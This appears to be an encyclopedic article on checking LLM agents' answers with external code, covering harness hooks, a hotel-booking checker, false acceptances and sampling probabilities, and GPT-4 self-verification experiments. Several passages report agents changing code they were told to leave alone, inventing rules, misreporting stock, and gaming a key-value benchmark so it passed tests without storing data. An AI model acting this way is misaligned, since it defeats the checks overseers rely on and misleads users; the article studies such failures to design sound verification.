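# External programmatic verification of LLM agents' answers

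## How an agent's answer is checked by code

In external programmatic verification, an ordinary program running outside a large language model accepts or rejects the model's answer against written requirements. The check is external because a model can state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and its assessment of that answer can be wrong in the same way. Software developers have long checked code like this with compilers and test suites. The same method can check a hotel booking, a payment schedule or a mathematical proof.

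Many of the systems that need such a check are agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop where it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. A tool may be a web search, a database query or a command on a computer. The harness is the ordinary software that runs the tools and controls the loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents how this loop works in its own harness. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the tools. The model replies with text, tool requests or both, and the harness runs any requested tools and sends back the results. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, and that reply is the final answer.

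By default, then, the model determines when the work is finished. A developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but a cap only stops a run without testing what it produced. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the customer the flight is booked. The task succeeded only if the database contains a reservation, which a program can check.

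### A hotel search, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent for a hotel room for three nights that costs no more than 400 in total, is within 1 km of a conference venue, is rated at least 4.5, and is quiet. Each room the agent proposes is a candidate, meaning an answer that has not yet been accepted.

The work starts before any candidate exists. Somebody has to write the requirements as tests, and the requirements in that written form are the specification. Three of the conditions on the hotel turn into comparisons without much thought:

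```python
# taken from the user's request
NIGHTS, MAX_TOTAL, MAX_KM, MIN_RATING = 3, 400, 1.0, 4.5

def check(hotel_id, db):
    h = db.get(hotel_id)
    if h is None:
        return ["no such hotel"]
    failures = []
    total = NIGHTS * h["price_per_night"]
    if total > MAX_TOTAL:
        failures.append(f"total {total} is over {MAX_TOTAL}")
    if h["km_to_venue"] > MAX_KM:
        failures.append("too far from the venue")
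    if h["rating"] < MIN_RATING:
        failures.append("rating too low")
    return failures      # an empty list means "accept"
```

The function takes only the hotel's identifier from the agent. It fetches the price, distance and rating from the database and takes the length of the stay from the request. The agent therefore cannot change the total by misquoting the price, and if it makes up a hotel, the function returns "no such hotel".

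An agent may change the question it is meant to answer, so the check has to guard against this. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) describes a system for proving that a program eventually stops. The model supplies a quantity that cannot shrink forever, and symbolic tools test whether it shrinks on every pass through a loop. The prompt forbids the model to alter the program, but in the experiments it sometimes did, so the pipeline also tests that the code is unchanged. In the hotel example, the equivalent would be an agent that shortened the stay to two nights, which would bring the total for a room at 140 a night down to 280, comfortably within budget.

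With the test in place, the agent searches and proposes a room at 140 a night, 0.4 km from the venue and rated 4.7. The harness runs `check`. Three nights cost 420, so the function returns one failure and the harness rejects the room.

When a candidate fails the check, the system can request another with more or less detailed feedback. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a design of this kind for planning problems, describes feedback ranging from a bare "No, try again", through a message naming one fault, to a list of every fault. A checker may even suggest a repair. The termination system gives detailed feedback by adding the verifier's diagnostics to the next prompt, and it continues until a candidate passes or the budget runs out.

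After being told that 420 is over the limit of 400, the agent proposes a room at 130 a night, 0.8 km away and rated 4.6. The total is 390, the list of failures is empty, and the harness releases the answer. If no answer had passed within the allowed number of attempts, the harness would have abstained, which means returning the reasons for the last rejection instead of an answer. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) allow one repair before their system abstains. They point out that abstaining is safe but useless. Because a system that never answers never breaks a rule, they report both how often theirs completes a task correctly and how often it commits a violation.

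The whole procedure goes by the name search-then-verify: produce candidates by sampling, lookup or revision, and release only one that passes.

### What the check leaves out

The user asked for a quiet room, but `check` doesn't test for that, so the room at 130 a night may be above a nightclub. This is an unenforced constraint, a requirement that the task stated but that nothing tested before release. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go wrong without any attacker, includes a simpler example in which the user sets a hotel budget below 800 yuan and the agent books a room at 1,200. Comparing the price with the budget would have stopped that booking, but code can't test for quiet until someone defines it.

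A hallucinated constraint is a different fault, in which the model makes up a requirement or falsely states that one is met. An agent does the second if it tells the user that the room above the nightclub is quiet, with no evidence either way. In another example, from *HINTBench*, a database shows zero stock and the agent tells the customer that the item is available. Checks like those above are good at catching false statements if the fact is in a record and the code reads that record instead of the agent's account of it.

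Invented requirements are harder to catch. Suppose the agent assumes the user wants breakfast and discards every hotel without it. Every room it offers can pass `check` even though it has discarded the best one. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent that invents a business rule and silently drops duplicate refund requests. A test suite with no test for duplicate refunds would not catch this.

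Chen and colleagues add a check at the step where requirements become tests. In their system, one agent reads the request and passes instructions to others. That agent must write each requirement as a word-for-word quotation from the request plus a condition that code can evaluate, and the harness drops any item whose quotation does not appear in the request. For example, it would drop "breakfast included" if the request never mentioned breakfast. The check would not catch a requirement that the agent forgot to list, since there is no quotation to compare, or an accurate quotation attached to the wrong condition.

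On identical runs with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the code check caught 78.7% of the decisions that violated a requirement, while a model asked to do the same job caught 59.0%. When the researchers replaced the extracted list of requirements with a perfect one, no violations got through. So the code check's misses came from errors in turning the request into tests, and the comparison itself was sound. The tasks were synthetic and built so that code could score them exactly, which is the most favourable setting for a code check.

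The price in the table can also be out of date. If the hotel now charges 145, the stay costs 435, and the answer is wrong even though the arithmetic in `check` is correct. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish three gaps that cover such cases. "Quiet" falls into the requirement gap, between what people want and what somebody wrote down. The stale price falls into the model gap, between the world and the description of it that the checker relies on ("model" here does not mean a language model). The evaluation gap occurs when the checker fails to enforce the written requirement. For example, if a programmer forgets to multiply by the number of nights, the checker accepts a room at 390 a night.

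A formal proof can close the evaluation gap for a fixed specification and a fixed description of the world. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed in an open and changing world. People often discover what they want only when they see the result. For example, a company may realise that refunds need human approval only after its agent has paid out a four-figure one. A fuller description of the world may still omit something. Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions for tightly bounded problems, such as the arithmetic of an 8-bit adder. A hotel booking is not tightly bounded, but fetching the live price at the moment of booking considerably narrows the gap between the description and the world.

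Retrying makes omissions in a check more dangerous, because the agent learns something about what passes from each rejection. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a database that keeps values under names. No one had written down that the store must actually keep the values, and the agent's version regenerated the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. It ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test.

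### Sound, repeatable and correct

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a candidate answer that breaks the written specification. It may still accept a room above a nightclub for a user who wanted quiet, if the specification doesn't mention quiet. Its guarantee also covers only the data it reads, so it can miss a violation that the data don't show.

A false acceptance is a candidate that passes the check but violates the written requirements. Papers often call it a false positive. Krentsel and colleagues use the term more broadly, for anything that passes but would violate what people actually want under real conditions, so by their definition even a sound verifier can produce them. Comparing counts from different papers requires knowing which standard each paper applied.

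A false rejection, or false negative, is a correct candidate that fails. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) mentions a rule that does not recognise "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same answer. Inconsistent units can cause both false rejections and false acceptances in the hotel search. If one supplier records distance in metres, a hotel 800 metres away is compared as 800 and fails. If another rates hotels out of ten, a mediocre 6.0 passes the threshold of 4.5.

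None of these errors would show up as inconsistency, since `check` returns an empty list every time it runs on the ten-point hotel. Afoud and Wu (2026) observe in *VReAct* that "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness". A program passes any candidate whose fault lies outside the condition the program tests. Repeatability is still useful, because a developer who finds a wrong verdict can reproduce it, correct the line responsible and rerun every earlier candidate.

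### Code, model judges and mixtures

The function above is a deterministic check, a program outside the model that returns the same verdict whenever it runs on the same candidate and data. The usual alternative is a model judge, a language model that assesses its own candidate or another model's. Anthropic's guide to evaluations lists code-based graders as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Model-based graders handle nuance and free-form text, but they cost more, vary from run to run, and need calibration against human judgments.

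A model judge can assess a requirement such as "quiet" by reading two hundred guest reviews and finding that eleven complain about bass. Several systems therefore use code to check some constraints and a model judge to check others. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model breaks an instruction into separate constraints and sorts them into two groups. The model writes a Python program to test each constraint of logic or format. A model judge assesses constraints of meaning or tone, though the researchers concede that its verdicts are never absolute. If a program still fails to run after three attempts at repair, a judge assesses that constraint too. A logic solver then combines the results.

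Someone or something must decide which requirements to check with code and which to leave to judgment. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt that lets the model write checking code only if it is completely sure that the code tests the requirement exactly. Otherwise the model must return "NONE". It is doubtful that models can follow such an instruction reliably. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) had four models sort 832 conditions, drawn from regulations, benchmarks and an agent's own rules, into those that a fixed procedure can settle, such as "Logs are retained for twenty-four months", and those that need judgment, such as "the disclosure is adequate". The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. On the agent's rules, they all erred towards code, wrongly classing between 29% and 71% of the judgment conditions as checkable.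 A newer reasoning model did worse, at 92%. Another language model supplied the reference labels for these rules, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the direction of the error matters because a requirement wrongly sent to code produces a clean pass that no one reviews.

For example, a model asked to encode "quiet" for the hotel might write a line that searches the hotel's description for the word. The line would run and return the same result every time, but it would mostly measure how the hotel advertises. Rhodes proposes to admit a generated check only if it reads fields that the agent cannot write, changes its verdict when those fields change, and keeps its verdict when the record is reworded. The word search fails the last condition because its verdict changes when "quiet" is replaced with "peaceful". A faithful encoding would need a measurement, such as a noise level in decibels,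 and the user's agreement that it represents what they meant. Without both, a judge or the user should check the requirement.

Many agents also run code and then assess the result themselves, which is easily mistaken for external verification. Anthropic's documentation describes a coding agent that edits a file, runs the test suite, sees three tests pass, and reports that it has fixed the bug. The passing tests were good evidence, but the verdict came from the model, which could have misread the output, run the wrong tests, or stopped without running any. If the harness runs the tests and reads the result, the verdict comes from a program instead. V and colleagues count models trained to check their own work with tools as a kind of verifier, which shows how loosely the literature uses the word.

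Some methods combine code with model judgment. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) splits the checking of a finished run among six language-model roles, which extract claims, turn them into obligations, execute procedures and review the evidence. A deterministic program coordinates the roles and combines their results into a verdict. The verdict still depends partly on the models' conclusions, but unlike a model's opinion alone, it comes with a record, which may include a runnable counterexample that anyone can replay and dispute.

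### When a verdict binds

A perfectly good check achieves little if the agent can ignore it. Afoud and Wu, who tried out their design in a small pilot, set conditions for calling something verification at all. The verdict must come from a component separate from the one that produced the candidate. The controlling software must enforce it, so that it does not reach the agent as advice to take or leave. And the number of rejections must be finite, with abstention at the end of them rather than a degraded answer. (They also want each check tied to one level of the specification, so that a rejection shows where the fault arose. That is a feature of their architecture more than a condition for a check to bind.)

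The hotel agent can meet these conditions with a simple setup. Anthropic's harness lets a developer attach a function, called a hook, that runs before a tool call and can block it. The model then receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result. If `check` runs in a hook before the booking tool, the agent cannot use that tool to book a room at 420, whatever it has concluded about the room. The developer would add a counter that ends the run after, say, five rejections. The agent must also be unable to edit the hotel table, the constants or the function, because otherwise the check would not be separate from the agent.

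A checker can be more or less separate from the agent. Afoud and Wu accept a separate model call as external if it sees only restricted input. They add that a judge which is the same model as the agent and reads the same tool outputs technically meets this condition but defeats its purpose, because the two share blind spots. They also distinguish loop controls from verification. Refusing repeated identical tool calls or limiting the number of turns can make an agent behave much better without testing whether its answers are correct. An experiment that adds such controls together with a checker therefore does not show that the checker alone caused the improvement.

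### From generate-and-test to LLM-Modulo

The idea of checking generated answers with code is much older than language models. By the 1970s AI researchers commonly described problem solving as generate-and-test, in which a generator produces candidate solutions and a test recognises the correct ones. Generating good candidates was the hard part. In chess, the test for checkmate is simple, but nobody had a generator that produced only winning moves, so programs had to search enormous numbers of alternatives. Language models are a new kind of generator that can propose plausible answers even to requests no one has ever formalised.

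In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University turned this into an explicit architecture, LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics check correctness, including whether each step is possible when it is reached, whether the times fit, and whether there are enough resources. Soft critics assess style and preference, and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the critics' objections in the next prompt, and a plan counts as a solution once at least all the hard critics accept it. In the hotel search, hard critics would check price, distance and rating, and a soft critic would probably assess "quiet".

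People stay out of the inner loop. Experts help build the critics once per domain, and users help complete the specification once per problem. The reason, given in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), is that a person who keeps prompting a model until the plan looks right may be steering it with their own knowledge of the answer, which raises the question of who certifies that the final answer is correct.

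Both papers also claimed that language models cannot plan, and cannot check their own plans because they accept bad ones and reject good ones. That claim was based on models up to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus and is now out of date, though benchmark results for the architecture itself continued to accumulate. The case for having code check a model's answers does not depend on that claim. According to Rhodes, running a check in code takes microseconds and a model judge takes seconds, so where code can settle a requirement exactly, there is little reason to ask even a strong model.

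In LLM-Modulo, any guarantee comes from the hard critics and covers only what they test. Whether the system finds an answer depends on the model. If only one hotel in the city meets every requirement and the model never proposes it, even a perfect checker will reject every candidate until the system runs out of attempts.

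## What probability theory predicts about sampling and checking

A search can fail because the model never proposes a correct answer, the checker rejects a correct answer, or the checker accepts a wrong one. Extra attempts help when the model is rarely right or the checker is too strict, but they help much less when the checker accepts wrong answers.

### A formula for success

Suppose that a model's candidate answers to a single task are independent and that each is correct with probability p. The checker accepts a correct candidate with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, so its false acceptance rate is f and its false rejection rate is 1 − τ. A perfect checker has τ = 1 and f = 0.

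Probabilities apply even to a deterministic check because the candidate that the model produces varies by chance. If 5% of the model's wrong answers have a fault that the check does not test for, then f = 0.05.

One candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. It is accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Suppose the harness draws candidates one at a time and releases the first that passes. For candidate number i to be a correct release, the i − 1 candidates before it must all have failed, which has probability (1 − s)^(i−1), and candidate i must be correct and pass, which has probability a. Adding these up over N attempts gives a geometric series:

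success after N attempts = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N−1) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same formula holds when a system draws all N candidates at once and picks one at random from those that pass.

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that at least one candidate passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s, the precision ceiling, is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. It does not depend on N, so more sampling does not change it. With a perfect checker, the ceiling is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is coverage, the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct.

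The ceiling is easier to remember as odds. Among accepted candidates, the odds of correct to wrong are (τ/f) × p/(1 − p), which is the model's odds of being right multiplied by τ/f. If τ equals f, the checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and the released answers are no better than the model's unchecked ones.

### Five worked cases

The table shows the outcome of ten attempts at each of two tasks, one that the model solves on 20% of attempts and one that it solves on 2%.

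| p | τ | f | Correct answer released | Wrong answer released | Nothing released | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 89% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 65% | 0% | 35% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 78% | 16% | 6% | 83% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 18% | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.05 | 15% | 36% | 49% | 29% |

On the easier task, a checker that rejects half of all correct answers cuts success at ten attempts from 89% to 65%. About 21 attempts bring success back to 89%, and it still approaches 100% as attempts increase. A checker that accepts every correct answer and only 5% of wrong ones has a higher success rate at ten attempts, 78%, but more attempts can never raise it above 83%.

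On the harder task, accepting the same 5% of wrong candidates lowers the ceiling on the success rate much further, to 29%, because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones by 49 to 1. At ten attempts the success rates are still close, at 18% with the perfect checker and 15% with the leaky one. But the perfect checker abstains in the remaining runs, while the leaky one releases a wrong answer in 36% of all runs. At a hundred attempts, the success rate reaches 87% with the perfect checker but only 29% with the leaky one.

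False rejections therefore increase the number of samples needed, and false acceptances reduce accuracy, especially on hard tasks. For an accuracy ceiling of 95% with τ = 1, a checker can accept at most about one in 76 wrong candidates when p = 0.2, but only about one in a thousand when p = 0.02.

A leaky checker can also look efficient. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that sampling until an answer passes takes 1/s draws on average, where s is the probability that a draw passes. On the hard task, that is 50 draws with the perfect checker and between 14 and 15 with the leaky one, which stops earlier mostly because it has accepted a wrong answer.

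Samples are not always available, and then false rejections matter more. With a single attempt the formula reduces to τp, so any checker that rejects correct answers lowers the success rate. Iyengar found this in data from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real software issues. One agent's patches resolved 32.5% of issues on a single run. Filtering them through a model judge lowered that to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good patches and the agent had no second try. (That scoring treats abstaining as no better than being wrong. Where a wrong patch is expensive, the filter might still be worth having.)

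### Uneven tasks

Putting a benchmark's average solve rate into the formula can badly overstate coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, has an average solve rate of 27% on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Iyengar calculates 61% from the solve rates of the individual problems. Coverage is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, so ten attempts at one of them usually all fail.

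Variation in p across tasks also lowers the average ceiling. Suppose half of all tasks have p = 0.38 and half have p = 0.02, which keeps the average at 0.2. With τ = 1 and f = 0.05, the ceilings are 92% and 29%, which average to 61%, compared with 83% when every task has p = 0.2.

Adding a second model helps less than one might expect, because models tend to fail on the same problems. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two models added 1.6 percentage points of coverage, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

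Even when some of a model's sampled answers are correct, a system still needs a way to select one of them. Majority voting, which releases the most common answer, needs no checker. On MATH, its accuracy with Llama-3-8B-Instruct stays near 43% while coverage rises to 98%, so for more than half of the problems the model produces a correct answer that voting doesn't select. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the difference. If Δ is the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of its closest rival, voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples to be reliable, whereas a scorer that always ranks the correct answer highest needs on the order of 1/Δ. For a gap of 0.1, that is roughly 100 samples for voting and 10 for the scorer. If the model's most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples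 makes voting more likely to select it.

### When more judges make things worse

A natural response to an unreliable model judge is to ask several and take the majority. Whether this helps depends on how their mistakes overlap. Let T_k be the probability that a majority of k judges accepts a correct candidate, and F_k the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Since the odds at the ceiling are proportional to T_k/F_k, going from one judge to k lowers the ceiling exactly when

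F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1

that is, when the vote increases false acceptances by a larger factor than it increases correct ones.

Iyengar gives a constructed example. Suppose 60% of wrong answers are plausible enough that each judge accepts them with probability 0.75, and the other 40% are so bad that each judge accepts them with probability 0.05. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers. A very large panel accepts 60%, because it almost always accepts the plausible ones and almost never accepts the bad ones. If the judges all agree on each correct answer and accept 90% of them, the panel also accepts 90%. With p = 0.4, the ceiling falls from 56% with a single judge to 50% with the panel.

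Real judges come close to this on some tasks. Iyengar used existing verdicts from eight model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one randomly chosen judge's verdict with the majority of nine such verdicts raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The condition for a lower ceiling held on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling hardly changed, and measured success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

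The same judges' disagreements were more useful on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nine verdicts cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64. A panel of judges is therefore worth testing on a sample of labelled answers before paying for it. Running a deterministic check nine times leaves T_k and F_k unchanged. A second program helps only if it tests something the existing one doesn't.

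### The test on programming benchmarks

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is the best-known empirical test of the ceiling. It used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks with a few unit tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions that other researchers had built with many more tests. The original tests served as the checker and the extended tests as the standard of correctness, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false acceptance. For example, one task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also dropped the decimal part of each number, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

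The researchers drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. For each model, they compared accuracy on a single attempt with accuracy among the programs that passed the original tests, which is the precision ceiling. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and the relationship between the two accuracies was close to linear across several model families. For some weaker models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling with those tests could have closed the gap.

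They then gave a correct program 1 point, no program 0, and a wrong program that passed a penalty of between 0 and 8 points. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even with computing time treated as free. At a high enough penalty, the best number was zero, so it was better not to use the model at all.

Later attempts should be worse than earlier ones, even though the model has no memory of its failures, because reaching a fifth attempt is evidence that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. The model solves them on 87% of attempts and hard tasks on 13%. The checker accepts all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. One rejection therefore raises the probability that the task is hard from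 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%. On a hard task, 63% of accepted programs are wrong. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, only the first two attempts are worth making.

The best number of attempts was not low for every model. It was much higher for the Code Llama and Command families, especially when errors did little harm, because their share of wrong programs rose much more slowly with the number of attempts. The researchers could not explain the difference. Much of the overall effect came from tasks with particularly poor tests, and every model tested is now old. The figure of under ten attempts depends on the models, the tests and the harm an error does, although the argument about hard tasks and false acceptances does not rely on the models of 2024.

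Later work supports the link between long searches and wrong answers. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports how human experts regraded mathematical solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. When the first accepted solution came within two attempts, it was wrong 28% of the time. This rose to 35% for three to four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Regrading by two model judges showed the same trend but far fewer errors, at most 24% and 13% in the hardest group. Probability theory predicts this trend. If a checker accepts one candidate in N, then s is about 1/N, and as s gets closer to f, false acceptances must make up a larger share of accepted answers. With τ = 1 and f = 0.05, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong when half of all candidates pass, and 37% are wrong when one in eight passes.

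Using the HumanEval programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication, but he measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas the earlier ceilings concern the share of passing programs that are wrong. As models get stronger, the first share can rise while the second falls, because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time with f = 0.015, and a strong one is right 90% of the time with f = 0.31. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

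Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found the same pattern for model judges. A judge built on Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradicted themselves visibly, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. Developers should therefore remeasure a checker's error rate when they switch models. Adjusting the pass mark may be enough for checkers that give a score, but unit tests have no pass mark to adjust. Iyengar found that a stronger Llama model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of 19 scoring models, and that the effect disappeared once he reset each pass mark so that 90% of correct answers passed.

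### Is checking easier than solving?

People often defend checking with an argument from computational complexity. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the size of the problem. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can quickly solve. If P and NP are different, some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. A standard example is graph colouring, which means giving each point in a network one of n colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take an enormous search, but *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) points out that checking one takes a single loop over the connections.

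This is a good argument for writing the loop, but it does not show that a language model asked to check a colouring will do it well, because the model may not run the loop. Stechly and colleagues argued that a problem's complexity should be largely irrelevant to a model that works by something like approximate retrieval, and GPT-4 did often reject valid solutions in their experiments. That view of models has not held up well, but the complexity argument still does not establish that models are good at checking. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that checking is easier for a model than solving, on the grounds that most people believe P ≠ NP and that models are aligned with most people. But a widely shared belief about algorithms is not evidence of how accurately a model checks.

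A model can learn to check solutions that it cannot produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes training a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. The model learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones without learning to produce valid routes itself. However, it was a small model trained for one synthetic task, whereas most model judges are general-purpose models following a prompt.

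Such judges often get little benefit from the fact that checking an answer can be easier than solving the problem. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as judges, all from 2025 or earlier, and found that they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems their own solutions were often wrong, so they rejected correct ones. In the hard group, 39% of false rejections involved a mistake of this kind.

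Some tasks have no easy check for code either. Code can confirm that a hotel costs under 400 with one lookup, but to confirm that it is the cheapest suitable hotel, it has to go through all of them. Confirming that a delivery route is the shortest may take as much searching as finding it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) relates checkable tasks to NP by treating the missing context, such as a database record, as the certificate that makes the check quick. It presents this as an analogy, not a formal equivalence, and puts tasks with no efficient checker in a separate category.

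Producing an answer can even be easier than checking one when many answers are correct, because a model needs to find only one of them, while a checker has to judge whatever it receives. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of naming two networks with different structures. Anyone can do this by drawing two networks with different numbers of connections, but deciding whether two arbitrary networks differ in structure takes more work.

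Complexity theory therefore helps a developer find tasks where an exact program that needs little compute is possible. The success of a search depends on τ and f, and the theory does not give their values.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats attempts as independent draws with fixed probabilities, and agents often break this assumption. A model may return the same answer several times, so ten attempts may count as fewer than ten independent ones. Feedback changes the distribution an agent draws from between attempts. Huang and colleagues prove that a suitably built model can use feedback to become more likely to succeed with each attempt, which repeated sampling cannot do. Feedback can also raise f, as it may have done with the key-value store, and the calculation above does not include this effect.

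A developer also has to estimate p, τ and f from a labelled sample, because in use nobody knows which accepted answers are wrong. Iyengar's planning method does this, and on new tasks its division of a budget between models, samples and checks came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Its forecasts were less impressive. With real tests on programming-contest problems, its predictions of success at large numbers of samples were off by 2.1 points on average, compared with 2.8 for extending the curve. Its large advantage on MATH came from a simulated checker whose errors followed the formula's assumptions.

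Very low error rates are especially hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that f is below one in a thousand, as the hard task above required, a tester needs about 3,000 independent wrong candidates with no false acceptances.

*ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves that when the checker is imperfect, it is generally impossible to predict accuracy with many samples from accuracy with few. Measuring accuracy directly takes many generated answers. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) calculates that, for 100 questions, a standard design needs 192,000 answers to estimate accuracy to within about three percentage points at every number of samples from 1 to 64. The paper's own design, which returns to every question in each round so that differences between questions do not add noise, needed 79,133.

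All of these quantities depend on what counts as correct. If Stroebl and colleagues had used the original tests as both the checker and the standard of correctness, f would have been zero by definition, the ceiling would have been 100%, and the program that cut off the decimals would have counted as a success.

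## Experiments that change only the checker

The most direct way to measure what a checker contributes is to change only the checker and keep the same model and tasks. Puzzles suit this design because a short program can check answers to them exactly. That program can be the checker in one condition and the final scorer in all of them.

The best-known experiment of this kind, published by Stechly and colleagues in 2024, compared GPT-4's checks of its own answers with a program's checks. Its figures are out of date because later models solve many of the same puzzles outright, but it still shows how a bad check can do more harm than no check.

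### GPT-4 on four puzzles

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The second puzzle is graph colouring. In Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. Mystery Blocksworld tests how much a model relies on familiar words. It has the same logic as Blocksworld, but its actions and conditions have misleading names. For example, an action called "succumb" requires a condition called "pain".

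GPT-4 attempted 100 instances of each puzzle. In the self-checking condition, it proposed an answer and then judged it in response to a separate prompt. If it rejected the answer, the next prompt included all earlier answers and critiques. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds, and if GPT-4 never accepted an answer, its last one counted.

In another condition, a sound verifier replaced GPT-4 as the judge. It evaluated the arithmetic, checked each connection in the graph, or executed the plan step by step. The researchers also tried resampling, in which they gave GPT-4 the original prompt repeatedly, with no history or feedback, until the verifier accepted an answer.

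| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier, bare verdict | Sound verifier, first error named | Sound verifier, 15 fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

With 100 instances per puzzle, a difference of a few points may be due to chance. The fall from 16% to 2% on colouring and the gains from the sound verifier in the first three rows are too large for that. Extra attempts alone do not explain the gains, because a majority vote over 15 answers scored 6%, 14%, 42% and 4%, almost the same as a single answer. GPT-4 often produced a correct answer in one of its attempts, but an external verifier had to identify it.

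### Why self-checking failed on colouring and helped in Blocksworld

To measure GPT-4's errors as a judge, the researchers had it assess a separate set of answers, many of which they had constructed themselves.

| Puzzle | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79.3% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 84.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2.9% | 0.5% |

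When GPT-4 checked graph colourings, it rejected 95.8% of the correct ones. It was about as likely to accept a wrong colouring as a correct one, so its acceptance carried no useful information. Suppose it colours 100 graphs and gets 16 right. At these rates, it rejects about 15 of the 16 correct colourings and 79 of the 84 wrong ones. To have 16 correct colourings again, it must get 15 of those 94 graphs right in the next round, which is about the same success rate as in the first.

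The later rounds did worse, probably because the prompts contained false complaints. When GPT-4 judged 100 correct colourings, it invented a connection in 72 cases. Usually it claimed that a line joined two points of the same colour. Occasionally it reversed the rule and objected that two points of the same colour were not connected. The program cannot invent connections because it reads them from the description of the graph.

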